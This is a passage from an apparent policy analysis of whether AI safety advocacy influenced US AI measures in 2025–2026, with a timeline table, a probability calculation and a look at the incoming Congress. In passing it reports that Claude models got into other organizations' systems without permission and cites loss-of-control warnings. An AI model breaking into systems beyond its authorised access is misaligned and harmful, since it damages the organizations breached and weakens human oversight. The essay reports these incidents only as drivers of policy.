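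The published blueprint came too late to have shaped the order. The White House had already planned to sign a version on 21 May, but cancelled the ceremony, reportedly because David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, feared that voluntary review would become something stricter. OpenAI could have made the blueprint's case in private, and so could the intelligence agencies. The agencies wanted a larger role in evaluating models, according to a Washington Post report cited in Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*.

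Hacking incidents are the best explanation for the measures of September and October. Anthropic alone had disclosed four cases in which Claude models got into other organizations' systems without permission. The accord's promise to keep models from hacking "in unintended ways" closely matches those incidents. Dario Amodei had also warned about loss of control and called for companies to pace the development of new models, with support from Altman and Elon Musk. But Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) reports that Trump blamed "negative forces" for such concerns and had repeatedly called warnings about AI a "hoax".

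The loss-of-control frame probably did not persuade Trump personally. When he first announced plans for a task force in September, he promised not to "hinder or stifle" the industry and said the existing courts could deal with anything bad. He may have signed the accord to answer public alarm before the midterm elections, which were five weeks away. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate.

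Shared wording is useful evidence of influence only when the words are unusual. The Energy Department would have used "Manhattan Project" without AI campaigners. "Alignment" is better evidence because it was a specialist term among AI safety researchers for years, and the accord uses it for something companies should monitor. But the signatories employ many of those researchers, so the word could have come from the companies rather than from campaigns in Washington. If so, advocates may have had more influence by working inside the labs than by briefing officials.

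| Step | What it served | Likely cause other than security advocacy |
|---|---|---|
| Commission's recommendation (November 2024) | Speed | Its standing job of watching China |
| Wright's "Manhattan Project 2" (February 2025) | Speed | The Energy Department's history and interests |
| British institute's new name (February 2025) | Safety, more narrowly defined | A wish to stay close to Washington |
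| American institute's new name (June 2025) | Mainly speed | A new president's hostility to regulation |
| AI Action Plan (July 2025) | Mainly speed | Company lobbying |
| Genesis Mission (November 2025) | Speed of scientific research | The national laboratories' need for a new mission |
| Order on state laws (December 2025) | Speed | Company opposition to state rules |
| Order on model review (June 2026) | Both | Fear of cyberattacks and ambitious agencies |
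| Order on the name "Super Intelligence" (September 2026) | Neither | Trump's liking for the name |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Safety, voluntarily | Hacking by AI agents |
| Super Intelligence Force (October 2026) | Both | The same incidents and the coming elections |

The causes in the last column are judgements, and several could be wrong. Some also overlap with advocacy. Amodei's warning about loss of control was advocacy by the head of a company with a large stake in the rules, and campaigners may have helped make the hacking incidents a national story. An incident can force a government to respond without determining how, and a government in a hurry can more easily adopt ideas that advocates have already worked out.

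Even many official steps can be weak evidence of advocates' influence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that security advocacy influenced the White House in 2026. She thinks a voluntary accord had an 80% chance of happening if advocacy mattered and a 60% chance if it didn't, because the hacking warranted some response either way. The accord should then raise her confidence that advocacy mattered from 50% to 57%. A compulsory licence for the largest training runs would be much stronger evidence. If she thought it had a 10% chance of happening with influential advocates and a 1% chance without them, it would raise her confidence from 50% to 91%.

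A government friendly to the industry might have chosen most of the measures adopted so far anyway. That could change in the new Congress, where Democrats will hold majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Representative Lori Trahan is reworking a bill that would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus that wants to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership.

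Congress could also produce better evidence about the past. Democrats have promised investigations and subpoenas covering AI companies and their ties to the White House, which might uncover drafts, emails and meeting records. Drafts of the June order could show whether officials considered making the review compulsory and, if so, related messages could show who talked them out of it.
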